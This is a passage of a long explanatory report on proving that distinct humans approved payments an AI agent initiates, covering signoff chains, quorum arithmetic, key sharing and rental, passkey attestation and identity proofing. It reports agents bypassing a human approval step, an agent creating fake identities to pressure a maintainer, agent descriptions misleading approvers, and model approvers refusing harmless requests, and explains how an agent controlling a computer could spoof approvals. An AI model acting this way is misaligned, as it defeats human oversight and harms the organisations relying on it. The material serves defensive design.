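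The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the card used the agent's description and 3% of the time when the card was drawn from the request. The successes with the second card were all actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone. The simulated approver compared the card with the user's task and never overlooked a difference, so the result is a best case. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Against this approver, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with either card, because the new card still included the explanation. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

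The study also tested both kinds of card on 15 language models, since some companies already use models as approvers. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card drawn from the request. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the new card, compared with none on the old one. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of a real message. Without them, the figure would be about 2%.

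These experiments show that the agent's description often leaves out the information an approver would need to catch an attack, and that a card drawn from the request usually includes it. No human subjects took part, so the results don't show how often a busy treasurer would notice an attack. Each test also had a single approver, so the experiments don't measure how much a second one adds.

### Proving who approved first

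If the company wants the chief financial officer to approve the transfer only after the controller has checked it, it needs evidence that the controller signed first. The orchestrator's timestamps can't provide that evidence.

Revision 03 of the quorum draft, from July 2026, tried to prove the order by linking the contexts. If C₁ is the controller's context and C₂ is the chief financial officer's, then C₂ had to contain

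`prev_context_hash = SHA-256(JCS(C₁))`

where JCS stands for the canonical spelling. Schrock claimed that nobody, including the operator of the service, could then reorder or backdate an approval without invalidating a signature.

The claim was wrong, because a context exists before anyone signs it. The orchestrator can write C₁, compute its hash and put the hash in C₂ before the controller has signed C₁. The chief financial officer signs C₂ first. The controller then signs C₁, perhaps after seeing that a superior has already approved. The orchestrator presents the approvals in the required order. Both signatures are valid, the link matches, and the written times increase as they should, so the record wrongly shows that the controller's check came first.

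Revision 04, from September 2026, withdraws the claim and links each approval to the completed one before it. Let S be a complete signoff, meaning the context together with the signature and the other data from the device. Schrock defines

```
link(S) = SHA-256(D || JCS(S))
```

The symbol `||` joins two byte strings. D is the fixed label `EP-QUORUM-SIGNOFF-CHAIN-v1` followed by a zero byte, which keeps these hashes separate from hashes computed for other purposes. The context stores the result as lowercase hexadecimal.

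If S₁ is the controller's completed signoff, the chief financial officer's context must now contain

`prev_signoff_hash = link(S₁)`

The first context in the chain must not contain a link field. The orchestrator can't compute link(S₁) until the controller has signed, because S₁ includes the controller's signature and nobody else can produce it. If the chief financial officer signed a context with an invented link, someone would later have to find a controller's signoff with exactly that hash, which is not practical. Even replacing the controller's signature with another valid one over the same context would break the link, so the chief financial officer would have to sign again.

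With this repair, the orchestrator can no longer prepare both contexts at once, so the chief financial officer has to wait for the controller. The company also can't convert old chains by adding the new hashes, since the officers never signed those. It must either collect new signatures or accept the old approvals under a policy that doesn't treat them as proof of who signed first. The payment system must read the requirement for the new chain from its own copy of the policy. Otherwise someone could present approvals without links and describe them as an ordinary quorum.

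The chain shows that one signature depends on another, but it gives no trusted time for either. An attacker with both keys could make both signatures today and date them last month. The chain also doesn't prove that the chief financial officer saw the controller's decision, because the device signs the link even if the screen shows nothing about it. It doesn't prove that either officer understood the payment or approved it freely, either.

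### The evidence for the scheme

The published tests for the quorum draft are cases with known answers. A verifier should accept two of the eleven cases in the main list and reject the other nine. Schrock has since added more cases, including chains signed in reverse. Three verifiers, written in JavaScript, Python and Go, must agree on every case.

One team wrote all three verifiers and keeps them in one repository, so they may share the same misunderstandings. They can also agree when the specification is wrong, because programs that correctly follow a faulty rule will agree with each other. Revision 03 had the ordering flaw even though Schrock already required the three verifiers to agree.

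The newer bundle check in the receipts draft has less evidence supporting it, with one verifier and 27 generated test cases. Someone outside the team wrote a verifier in Rust that passed 164 cases on 11 July 2026, but those cases came from an older set of tests, and the result predates the new chain by almost two months. Nobody has yet reported an independent implementation of the current quorum draft.

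The formal evidence has similar gaps. Schrock reports using Alloy, a tool that searches for counterexamples to a design, to check that no person or key in the model fills two places and that the links in an ordered chain form a single line without loops. A chain signed in reverse also has that shape, so the second check could pass even if the claim about signing order were false. A separate model in Tamarin, a tool for analysing cryptographic protocols, assumes perfect signatures and covers only a fixed 2-of-2 quorum, so it is not a proof for 2-of-3 or for k-of-n in general.

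Schrock does not claim a formal proof of the new chain. The argument for it is short and rests on familiar assumptions about signatures and hashes, so it is easier to believe than the argument it replaced. But the old claim remained in the text until revision 04, and a from-scratch implementation of the current text by an outside team would be a better test than a fourth verifier from the same repository.

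## Why does counting keys fail to count people?

A set of approvals from the treasurer and the controller could be byte-for-byte identical to a set from a treasurer who secretly holds both officers' keys. Schrock's check therefore has to accept both sets or reject both, and no other check of the same data could tell them apart.

### People, identifiers and keys

Some mismatches between people and keys do leave traces in the approvals. Schrock's verifier looks for them by comparing both approver identifiers and keys. This table shows the result, with `distinct_humans` at its default setting, when someone tries to get two approvals out of each arrangement:

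| Arrangement | Example | Comparing identifiers | Comparing keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one identifier, two keys | The treasurer enrols a phone and a backup token as treasurer-01 | Rejects | Passes |
| One person, two identifiers, one key | The treasurer enrols one key as treasurer-01 and controller-01 | Passes | Rejects |
| One person, two identifiers, two keys | The treasurer enrols a phone as treasurer-01 and a token as controller-01 | Passes | Passes |
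| Two people, one identifier, one key | The treasurer shares a token and its PIN with an assistant | Rejects | Rejects |

The verifier converts keys to a standard form before comparing them, because otherwise one key written in two ways could be counted as two. But the comparison probably catches less than it seems to, because a phone normally creates a new key pair for each account it registers. A treasurer who enrols the same phone under both identifiers will usually have two different keys, and both comparisons will pass.

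The draft's wording can hide this gap. Schrock's stated goal is that no human fills two places, and the error for a repeated identifier is `duplicate_human`. An auditor who finds no such error in the logs might conclude that the software compared people. None of the eleven main test cases covers, or could cover, one person with two identifiers and two keys, because the correct result would depend on a fact missing from the test data. Schrock assigns this case to enrolment, where someone can at least look at who is asking for the key.

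Kumaresan's counter-sign has the same limit. It counts repeated approvals from one enrolled approver once, whereas Schrock's verifier rejects the whole set. The counter-sign also requires applicants to prove at enrolment that they hold the key. This stops an employee from registering a colleague's public key as their own, but a treasurer who holds two keys can pass the test twice.

A shared key causes a different problem. If the treasurer's assistant signs with the treasurer's token, the verifier correctly counts one approval, but the name on the record is wrong. The count can also be wrong if the borrower is another approver. A controller who has their own key and borrows the treasurer's token can approve the transfer alone, even if both officers were enrolled correctly.

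### Effective quorum size

The effective quorum size is the smallest number of people who can together satisfy the rule, given who controls which keys. Zhu and colleagues instead use the authority cut, which counts signers and assumes that each controls their own credential.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, an action needs signatures from three of five keys. If Ana holds two of the keys, under two identifiers, and Ben, Carla and Dev hold one each, then Ana and Ben can together supply three signatures. The effective quorum size is therefore two people.

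To work it out for any k-of-n rule:

1. Count how many places on the roster each person can fill. Under Schrock's default setting, two keys under one identifier fill only one place.
2. List the people in order, starting with whoever can fill the most places.
3. Go down the list, adding up the places, until the total reaches k. The number of people you have added is the effective quorum size.

If c₁ is the largest number of places that one person can fill, c₂ the next largest and so on, this is the smallest m for which

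c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ ≥ k.

The method works because no other group of m people can fill more places than the m people at the top of the list. Here are the results for five places:

| Places each person can fill | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 people | 4 people |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 people | 3 people |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 people | 2 people |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1 person | 2 people |

In Ana's case, raising the threshold to four makes the rule require three people again. But Ben, Carla and Dev then couldn't approve anything without her.

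The simple method fails when people share keys. If Ana and Ben can both use the same two keys, adding their counts gives four places, but together they can fill only two. The method also fails when a rule requires approvals from particular roles, such as one from finance and one from security. If Ana has three finance identifiers and Dev has one in finance and one in security, Ana comes first on the list, but she can't satisfy the rule alone and Dev can. For such rules, someone has to test each person alone, then each pair, and so on until a group satisfies the rule, which is quick for a roster of five.

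Blockchain researchers use a similar measure called the Nakamoto coefficient, which is the smallest number of independent parties that together control enough of a network to compromise it, for example more than half of its computing power. The arithmetic is the same, but the parties are often companies or groups of miners, so a coefficient of three could mean three people or three firms with a thousand employees each.

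Both measures depend on knowing who controls what. The treasurer who secretly holds the controller's key won't report it, so the company's records will show an effective quorum size of two when the true figure is one. Because hidden control can only lower the true number, a figure calculated from the directory is an upper limit.

### The Ronin bridge

In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from the Ronin bridge. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* put the total at roughly 625 million dollars. The bridge moved assets between Ethereum and Ronin, a blockchain that the games company Sky Mavis ran. The thieves defeated a rule that required five of nine validators, computers with their own signing keys, to sign each withdrawal.

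Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, according to its Ronin postmortem, *Back to Building* (2022). The fifth signature came from a validator that belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had too many users to handle and asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access. Three months later, an attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee, moved through the company's systems to its four validators, and used the old access to obtain Axie DAO's signature.

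So one organisation could use five of the nine validators, although it officially controlled only four. The postmortem's statement that Sky Mavis "had nine validator nodes" seems to refer to the network's total, since it introduces plans to enlarge the network. If the other four validators had separate operators, a withdrawal officially needed approval from at least two organisations, but in practice one was enough.

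The number of people is harder to establish. Ronin does not claim that any single employee could use all five validators. The attacker started with one employee's access and then had to get further into the company's systems. If two administrators had to cooperate to use the validators, the effective quorum was two people, even though they belonged to one organisation. The theft shows that breaking into one company was enough to satisfy the rule, but not that one dishonest employee could have satisfied it in the course of ordinary work.

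There may also have been no human review to bypass. The validators were computers that signed withdrawals, and Sky Mavis promised that the new bridge would not release such large sums without human involvement. The company discovered the theft six days after it happened, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

The company's first account, Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), is inconsistent about the fifth key. One passage lists five hacked private keys, while another describes the attacker obtaining Axie DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server. If the second description is right, the attacker may never have possessed Axie DAO's key. The effective quorum size would be the same either way, because it depends on who can obtain a key's signature, whether or not they have a copy of the key.

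Sky Mavis originally set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network. It later raised the threshold to eight. An attacker with the same five validators would have needed three more, but the bridge would also stop if two validators failed. Sky Mavis called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to have more than 100 eventually. This explanation is only partly convincing, because nine validators with nine independent operators would have withstood this attack, and extra validators under Sky Mavis's control would not have helped.

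### Douceur's argument

Sky Mavis at least knew who was supposed to run each validator. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered networks in which nobody has that knowledge. The participants are computers that start with no information about one another and get it only through messages. They have no authority that they all trust. Each honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one presents as many as it can.

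Cryptography works normally in this model. A participant can use a digest of its public key as its identity, and nobody else can forge that participant's messages. But anyone can generate more keys. Douceur's central observation is that two strangers can directly prove they are distinct only by performing a task that one of them could not perform alone, which rules out signing a message with two different keys.

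Douceur then examined tasks that might show whether newcomers are distinct. Suppose every newcomer must solve a computational puzzle within a minute. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest machine the network has to admit can pass as 50 participants. If the newcomers don't all take the test at the same time, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create unlimited identities.

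Letting existing participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs 20 participants to vouch for them, 20 colluding participants can admit any number of invented newcomers. If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even a single weak attacker can present one identity to the first 20, another to the next 20, and so on. A network with 100 honest participants would then accept five identities from that attacker.

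A network without an authority could prevent one participant from posing as several only if its participants had nearly equal resources, tested everyone simultaneously and required more participants to vouch for each identity than there were faulty participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

The argument's assumptions don't hold for the company's roster. The company knew its three officers before any of them had a key, and it has an authority, the signer of the approver directory. A stranger can generate a million keys without getting any of them onto the roster. The company therefore needs the signer to make sure that each officer has only one identifier, and it doesn't need puzzles.

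*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice someone has to do it manually or in person. That would be a bottleneck for a network with millions of members, but three officers could visit the same office in one afternoon.

An organisation can also depend on an authority without realising it. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever allocated the addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have unintentionally removed much of that protection. A company could make the same mistake by creating approver identifiers automatically from its login accounts. If the IT department later lets employees have a second account for testing, some officers may be able to approve twice.

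Open platforms remain closer to Douceur's model. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an agent under test had created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve it.

### Why splitting a key doesn't help

It may seem that cryptography could enforce the number of people directly. In Shamir's secret sharing, a common way to split a key, any k shares determine the secret and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. For k = 2, the shares are points on a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is

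f(x) = 7 + 3x.

The treasurer gets f(1) = 10, the controller gets f(2) = 13 and the chief financial officer gets f(3) = 16. The secret is f(0), the point where the line crosses the vertical axis. One share doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. The treasurer and the controller together can calculate the secret as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime.

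The officers can also sign without ever putting the key back together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (2024), describe one way to do this. Their document comes from a research group associated with the IETF and is not a standard. In the first round, each participant creates fresh random numbers and publishes commitments to them. In the second, a coordinator sends out the message, and participant i returns

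zᵢ = rᵢ + c λᵢ sᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the participant's share of the key, rᵢ combines the participant's random numbers, and c is a number computed partly from the message. The weight λᵢ depends on which participants take part. In the example above, the weights are 2 for the treasurer and −1 for the controller. The coordinator adds the results:

z = Σ rᵢ + c Σ λᵢ sᵢ = r + c s.

The weighted shares add up to the whole key, s, so z is the same value a single signer would have computed from s and the combined random number r. The payment system can check the signature with ordinary single-signer software.

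With FROST, the payment system receives one signature and checks it with one public key. This is convenient, but it leaves less evidence about the officers than separate signatures do. The payment system can't tell which shares took part, so it can't compare identifiers or keys. FROST prevents one share from counting twice by requiring different numbers for different participants, but a treasurer with two shares can still run two participants on one laptop.

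Connolly and colleagues define a participant as an entity trusted to hold and use a share. They leave the choice of participants and the distribution of shares to others. One way to distribute shares is for a trusted dealer to create the whole key and split it. A dealer who keeps a copy can sign alone, so the effective quorum is one, whatever the threshold.

The signature also doesn't show that anyone read the message. A participant's software could automatically sign whatever the coordinator sends, and an application has to add its own checks to restrict this.

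Splitting a key still helps against theft, because a stolen phone gives the thief only one share. The company could split the key that its payment system uses to instruct the bank, and separately collect each officer's approval of the transfer. Schrock similarly accepts key splitting as part of a human quorum only if everyone who holds a share of the key also goes through the normal signing procedure.

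### Rented keys

Even a correct approver directory is misleading when an officer lets someone else use their key. The simplest way to do this is to hand over the phone and PIN. A cautious buyer might hesitate to pay for them, since the officer could cancel the key or take the phone back. The officer also risks the buyer approving more than they agreed on.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, removed much of this need for trust in the case of blockchain keys. Their system creates a key inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine can't read or alter. Not even the nominal owner learns the key. For each request, the system evaluates a policy

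Γ(P, m, st),

which equals 1 if person P may obtain a signature on message m when the system is in state st, and 0 otherwise. The owner could sell a buyer the right to approve one particular payment this week and keep every other use of the key. The policy can also stop the owner from signing anything that would interfere with the buyer's rights. The name for this arrangement is key encumbrance.

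The researchers built a working prototype on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs programs inside such protected areas. At October 2024 prices, setting up a policy cost about five cents, and adding it to a wallet about a tenth of a cent. They also tested the idea on staff credentials at Flashbots, which had issued non-transferable tokens to its employees and agreed to send one to an account with an encumbered key. The researchers could then have sold the use of the token without moving it to another account, but they gave the key to a real employee instead.

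Austgen and colleagues list accounts that need several signers among the systems at risk. A signer can sell access to one key, and a buyer who gets access to enough keys can steal the funds. The researchers did not build this attack, but it needs the same kind of control that they demonstrated with other keys. The technique also has a legitimate use. The holders of a key could privately agree that two of them must consent before it signs, which would raise the effective quorum size.

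Suppose the company enrolled its three officers in person and gave each of them one key. If the treasurer and the controller both rented their keys to the same buyer, the effective quorum size would fall from two to one until the rental ended, with no change in the directory or the approvals. A buyer can also sublet the access without the system detecting it, so even the software that holds the key may not show who is using it.

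Encumbrance also makes it easier for a fraudster to find an accomplice, because the two no longer have to trust each other. In the researchers' vote-buying system, a single transaction checks and transfers the voting rights and reserves the seller's payment. If any step fails, none of them takes effect.

These results don't carry over directly to the company's passkeys. A company that accepts keys only from phones and tokens it recognises could reject a key created in a rental system, although an officer could still lend someone their phone. The research also assumes that the protected area works perfectly, but real ones have leaked secrets. If a key leaked, the buyer would no longer have exclusive use of it.

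Austgen and colleagues recommend a defence called a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that someone has had unrestricted access to the secret key. After such a proof, nobody can prove that the key exists only inside a protected area, so a buyer can't be sure the owner won't use the key too. The proof needs to be given only once for each key.

The proof makes renting less attractive, but it doesn't show that the treasurer knows the key or that nobody else does. Anyone who knows a key can copy it. The proof also seems to fit poorly with passkeys in secure hardware, which protect a key partly by never revealing it to its owner.

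## How can a verifier tell that a person used the key?

An agent that obtained the treasurer's secret key could sign the 2.4 million dollar transfer as validly as the treasurer. Passkeys offer some protection against this, because the device adds a few facts about how someone used the key and signs them together with the context hash.

### Touch and unlock

These facts include flags, single bits that the device sets to yes or no. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), explains them. "User Present" means someone interacted with the device, for example by tapping a token in a USB port. "User Verified" means someone also unlocked the device, which Schrock requires for passkey approvals. If a tap were enough, anyone who picked up the treasurer's token could approve a payment.

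Neither flag identifies the person who used the key. An unlock PIN stays on the device, as NIST explains elsewhere in the guidelines, and the payment system receives only the flag. The flag is the same whether the treasurer unlocks the phone, a spouse unlocks it with a fingerprint the treasurer registered, or an assistant types the PIN. An optional extension can give the verifier more detail about the unlocking method, but it doesn't show whose fingerprint was used.

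The introduction to W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current WebAuthn standard, describes a passkey signature as proof that the user who registered the key was present and consented, but this is true only if nobody else can unlock the device.

The flags are also reliable only if the device sets them correctly. The standard allows the component that holds the key to be ordinary software on a general-purpose computer, so an agent could run a modified version that sets both flags with nobody present. If the agent also got that software's public key into the approver directory, the payment system would accept the signature. The flags are therefore evidence of a human action only if the company knows what kind of device set them.

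### Who holds the key

Schrock's receipts draft divides keys into three classes by who holds them. Schrock recommends class A, in which a phone, laptop or security key generates and keeps the key, and the approver uses the key through WebAuthn. A thief normally needs both the device and a way to unlock it to misuse the key.

Class B covers software keys, such as one in a keychain on the approver's computer. Schrock accepts them where WebAuthn is impractical, for example on a terminal without a graphical display. A plain software signature has no User Verified flag, so an agent that can use the keychain might sign without the approver.

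In class C, the operator of the approval service holds the key and signs after the approver logs in. Schrock includes this class only to describe older systems, and wants verifiers to treat such a signature as the operator's statement that the approver agreed. If one operator holds all three officers' keys, one dishonest administrator there might be able to supply both approvals for the transfer.

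Synced passkeys, which copy the secret key to a cloud account and from there to the owner's other devices, don't fit neatly into these classes. Schrock describes class A keys as device-bound, but a synced passkey can also sign the right context hash with the User Verified flag set. A company that wants keys fixed to one device should therefore also check the Backup Eligible flag, which shows whether the device could copy the key elsewhere. The Backup State flag shows whether it has done so. Neither flag shows how many copies exist or who has them.

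The highest of NIST's three assurance levels for authentication requires a key that nobody can export, so synced passkeys qualify only for the middle level. Syncing also exposes the key to anyone who takes over the cloud account, and some providers let users share passkeys. NIST advises agencies that serve the public to assume that users may share any syncable passkey. An employer has more control because it can manage its officers' devices and stop keys from leaving them.

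NIST points out that a determined user can share any authenticator, including a key fixed to one device. But if the controller lends the treasurer a token to cover a holiday, the controller has to do without it and can later take it back, whereas a passkey copied to the treasurer's phone may stay there unnoticed.

### Attestation at enrolment

Attestation lets a company learn what kind of device holds a key. When a security key generates a new key pair, it can return a signed statement that the public key comes from a genuine device of a particular model. The company checks this statement against a certificate from the manufacturer, which becomes another trust root. An agent can't produce such a statement with software it wrote itself.

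The device sends the attestation during registration, along with the new public key. Schrock recommends saving it then, so that verifiers can later establish that hardware holds the key. Ordinary approvals contain a signature and flags but normally no new attestation, so a company that didn't save the first one would probably have to enrol the officer again. Moving an old software key into a secure device wouldn't provide the evidence either. A device can attest only to keys it generated itself, as Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) note in *I-HITL*, an October preprint from Cornell Tech and Yale.

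NIST recommends attestation for the US government's own workforce. It advises public services not to turn away users who lack it, since few consumer products offer it and those users might switch to something weaker, such as codes sent by phone. The company has only three officers, so it can buy each of them a token that supports attestation.

An attestation describes the device at one moment. If malware takes over the treasurer's phone a month after enrolment, the original attestation still passes every check. On Android, an app can ask Google for a fresh report on the phone's integrity with each approval, but Breckenridge and colleagues warn that the report can miss an attack made on the core of the operating system since the phone last started. They found no equivalent on iPhones, where an attack at any time since enrolment could go unnoticed.

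### When the agent controls the computer

The preprint is mainly about whether a service can tell a person's approval from an agent's when the agent fully controls the person's computer. The researchers report that agents built on most of the AI models they tested sometimes bypassed a commercial service's human approval step.

One model of approval has three parties: a person, a computer and the service that carries out the action. An approval protocol should have two properties, completeness and approval-binding. Completeness means that the service accepts an approval when an honest person gives one and nobody interferes. Approval-binding means that the service never accepts proof of approval for a message that the person didn't approve.

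With only these three parties, no protocol can have both properties. In any protocol, the person follows some procedure for responding to a request. The agent can run a copy of that procedure on the computer, give it the request and make it answer yes. Everything the service receives passes through the computer, so the service receives exactly what a real approval would have produced and, by completeness, must accept it. The person never saw the request, so the protocol isn't approval-binding.

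The proof assumes that the person and the service start with no shared secret. A password created and typed on the same computer doesn't help, because the agent can read it. A secret they agreed on in person might help, but then the office where they met is a fourth party that the agent can't control. The researchers call such a party a trusted entity. It is usually a device, but it could also be a bank branch or an enrolment office.

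Adding a trusted device is necessary but not sufficient. The researchers prove that a secure protocol exists if and only if the device has a suitable connection on each side:

- **With the person.** Either the device can show the person something that the agent can't read, or the person can send the device something that the agent can't forge.
- **With the service.** Either the service can send the device something that the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something that the agent can't forge.

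A device could meet the first condition by privately displaying the payment with a random code and signing only after the person types that code into the computer. Or it could show the payment on a screen that the agent can't alter and wait for the person to press a physical button.

Attestation provides the second connection. Without it, the agent could generate its own key and present it to the payment system as the one from the treasurer's phone. The researchers conclude that the device must be able to attest to the key it generated. This requirement applies to devices that enrol through a network or computer the agent may control. If the treasurer took a token to an administrator, who registered it on a computer the agent had never controlled, the visit would seem to provide the same connection. The researchers leave in-person enrolment out of their comparison of devices.

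Ordinary security keys can attest to the cryptographic keys they hold, but they fail the first condition because they have no screen. The agent can display a $40 invoice while it sends the security key the context hash for the $2.4 million transfer. The treasurer's touch and PIN are real, both flags are set and the attestation is valid, but the treasurer has approved a payment they never saw. Schrock's class A includes these devices, though for the largest payments Schrock also requires a second display from an independent source. A quorum also gives some protection, as long as the agent doesn't control two officers' computers.

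### Approvers who want to hand over the job

An officer who is tired of approval requests might prefer to let the agent answer them. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore define a strong version of their goal, which must hold even if the person tries to hand approvals to the agent. For this, the attestation must also show that the person can't extract the key from the device. Their results for several methods are:

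| Method | Secure with an honest approver? | Secure if the approver tries to delegate to the agent? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text or email | No | No | An agent with access to the messages can read the code |
| Security key without a screen | No | No | The approver can't see what the key signs |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key derived from a recovery phrase | Yes | No | The owner can copy the key to the agent |
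| Ledger hardware wallet, key that can't leave the device | Yes | Yes | The wallet would need a purpose-built app |
| The researchers' prototype phone app | Yes | Yes | The phone's operating system must remain intact |

The strong version makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If the treasurer can copy the key, they can blame any disputed payment on the agent, and the signature can't disprove it. A signature from a key they can't copy is evidence that a person acted at the device, although that person may not have read the request.

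An approver who can't extract their key can't give the proof of complete knowledge that Austgen and colleagues recommend as a defense against rented keys. Losing that defense seems acceptable for three officers with company devices, because attestation can also exclude keys created in a rental system.

The researchers assume that an agent can't physically operate a device. They concede that a determined person could connect sensors or motors to let it do so, but consider having to do this a significant barrier. Setting up a motor to press a button doesn't seem very hard, though getting past a fingerprint sensor would be harder. They argue more convincingly that a treasurer who built such a machine could hardly claim that the agent had approved payments without their knowledge.

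### Marking which actions a human approved

An agent also has to authenticate itself to services, perhaps hundreds of times a day. If a person authorised the agent's work in advance, a service needs to check whether that person also approved the particular action requested. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a November preprint by an independent researcher, proposes separate marks for advance authorisation and approval of a particular action. The design has not been fully implemented.

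The approver first uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions open to the agent, an expiry date and the actions that need fresh approval. A separate program holds the agent's keys where the agent can't read them, and checks each request against the mandate before signing. The signed data contain two flags in place of User Present and User Verified:

- `mb` means that the agent is acting within its mandate.
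- `ha` means that a human approved this specific action.

If `ha` is set, the request must also include the approver's own passkey signature over a hash of data that includes the action. The service can check that signature instead of trusting the program that set the flag. For the invoice agent, the mandate might cover reading invoices and preparing payments but require fresh approval to release money. A request to read an invoice would then have only `mb` set, while a request to release money would also need `ha`.

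The treasurer may have signed the mandate months ago and never seen most of the actions it allows. So if software treated `mb` as human approval, one old signature could count towards the quorum for every later payment within the mandate.

Ganesan also defines four assurance levels, from AL0 for software keys to AL3 for keys in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code. These levels describe how well the system protects the agent's key, so even AL3 isn't evidence that a human approved anything.

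The `ha` flag doesn't establish a quorum, since the design describes one approver's signature per action and no threshold. The company would have to collect the second officer's signature and compare the two approvers itself. Ganesan also excludes attackers with administrator privileges on the user's machine, while Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent controls the machine completely. Under their assumption, the agent could trick an approver with a screenless security key into providing the signature that `ha` requires.

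### After a perfect device check

Suppose the company fixes all these weaknesses, so that every officer has a genuine phone, a key that can't leave it, a screen that the agent can't alter and a fingerprint check for each approval. When the payment system receives approvals from two phones, the company knows that on each phone, someone whose fingerprint it accepts approved this exact payment.

Proof that a person used the key doesn't identify that person. Breckenridge and colleagues don't address identity in their proofs, which involve one person and one device and assume the link between them. They suggest that in practice a service could establish the link at enrolment, for example by registering the device during a login before the agent gained control of the computer.

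That link is only as reliable as the login used to register the passkey. In one of W3C's sample registrations, the user may have logged in with an old username and password before creating the passkey. If the company enrolled its officers this way, anyone who knew the controller's password could register their own phone as the controller's. Every later approval from that phone would have the right flags and a valid attestation.

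If that person were the treasurer, the fingerprint checks wouldn't reveal it, because each phone compares a fingerprint only with those stored on that phone.

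## How can approvers be shown to be different people?

The company had its best chance to catch this treasurer when the second phone was added to the approver directory. Whoever handled the enrolment needed to check who held the phone and whether that person had already enrolled under another name.

Establishing who someone is doesn't establish that they are different from the other approvers, or vice versa. A genuine passport can show that an applicant is Jordan Chen without showing that Chen already has an approver identifier from an earlier job in the treasury. If two strangers walk into a room together, anyone can see that they are different people without knowing their names.

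Schrock leaves both questions to the organisation that runs the directory. A directory entry holds only the identifier, public key, key class, validity dates and the approver's roles, so the organisation has to record elsewhere which person each entry belongs to.

### Checking who someone is

Identity proofing means checking evidence that an applicant is the real person he or she claims to be. NIST devotes one volume of its Digital Identity Guidelines to it, mainly for US federal agencies and the services that check identities for them. If the company hired Chen as its new controller and followed the guidelines, it would do the following:

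1. Resolve the claimed identity to one person. The company collects Chen's name, date of birth, address and at least one government identifier, such as a passport number. If it employs two people called Jordan Chen, the number tells them apart.
2. Validate the evidence. Someone inspects the passport's security features or checks the digital signature on its chip. The company also compares Chen's details with records from the issuing authority, or from a regulated source that draws on them.
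3. Verify that the evidence belongs to the applicant, for example by comparing Chen's face with the portrait in the passport. Quiz questions about Chen's past addresses don't count for this step.
4. Enrol Chen and bind a key to the new account. If this happens in a later session, the company must first confirm that the same person has come back, using a code it gave Chen earlier or a biometric sample from the first visit. Otherwise Chen could pass every check and somebody else could register the phone.

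NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), which differ mainly in how hard it is to pass as someone else:

| Level | Where the check happens | Evidence | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Online or on site | One document or digital record | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | Online or on site | Two items, or one of the strongest kind | Basic forgeries, stolen documents, simple deception |
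| IAL3 | On site, with a trained agent attending in person or by video | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the service keeps | Advanced forgeries, theft and deception, and later denials by the applicant |

The middle level lets an applicant prove ownership of a document by returning a code sent to the postal address on record, but NIST warns that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter. At the top level, the applicant receives or registers the first key on site, in front of the agent.

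None of the levels guarantees that the applicant has only one account. Resolution is meant to pick out a unique individual, but NIST allows a service to give one person several accounts, for example one as a private citizen and one as a business representative. A service that does this must keep a record of all accounts that share a government identifier or the same basic details, and have a process for reviewing them for fraud.

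If the treasurer presents an excellent forged passport with the controller's name and the treasurer's own photograph, the treasurer's face will match the portrait. At IAL3, the service keeps the biometric sample to help with account recovery and to show later who enrolled. Even at that level, it may compare the sample with everyone else's but doesn't have to. If it doesn't, only the validation step can stop the treasurer from getting a second identifier.

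The simplest check for duplicates is to refuse any applicant whose government identifier is already on file. This takes almost no effort and catches an officer who enrols twice in their own name. But it misses someone who shows a passport first and a driving licence later, unless the company also compares names and dates of birth. It also misses someone who enrols through two outside identity services that keep separate records.

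### Looking for the same face or eyes

A biometric search can find a duplicate enrollment even when the identity documents differ. The software compares the applicant's face, fingerprints or irises with those of everyone already enrolled. How well this works depends heavily on how many people are enrolled.

Let f be the false match rate, the probability that the software wrongly matches samples from two different people. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of false matches is

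N(N − 1)/2 × f.

The formula holds even though twins are far more likely to match than strangers, as long as f is the average over all pairs. Here are the results for two illustrative rates:

| People | Pairs | False matches at 1 in 10,000 | False matches at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0045 | 0.000045 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 50 million | about 500,000 |

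A group of ten approvers will almost certainly never produce a false match. At the same error rate, a national scheme with a million members would produce half a million false matches to investigate. At five minutes each, that would take one person working full-time about twenty years.

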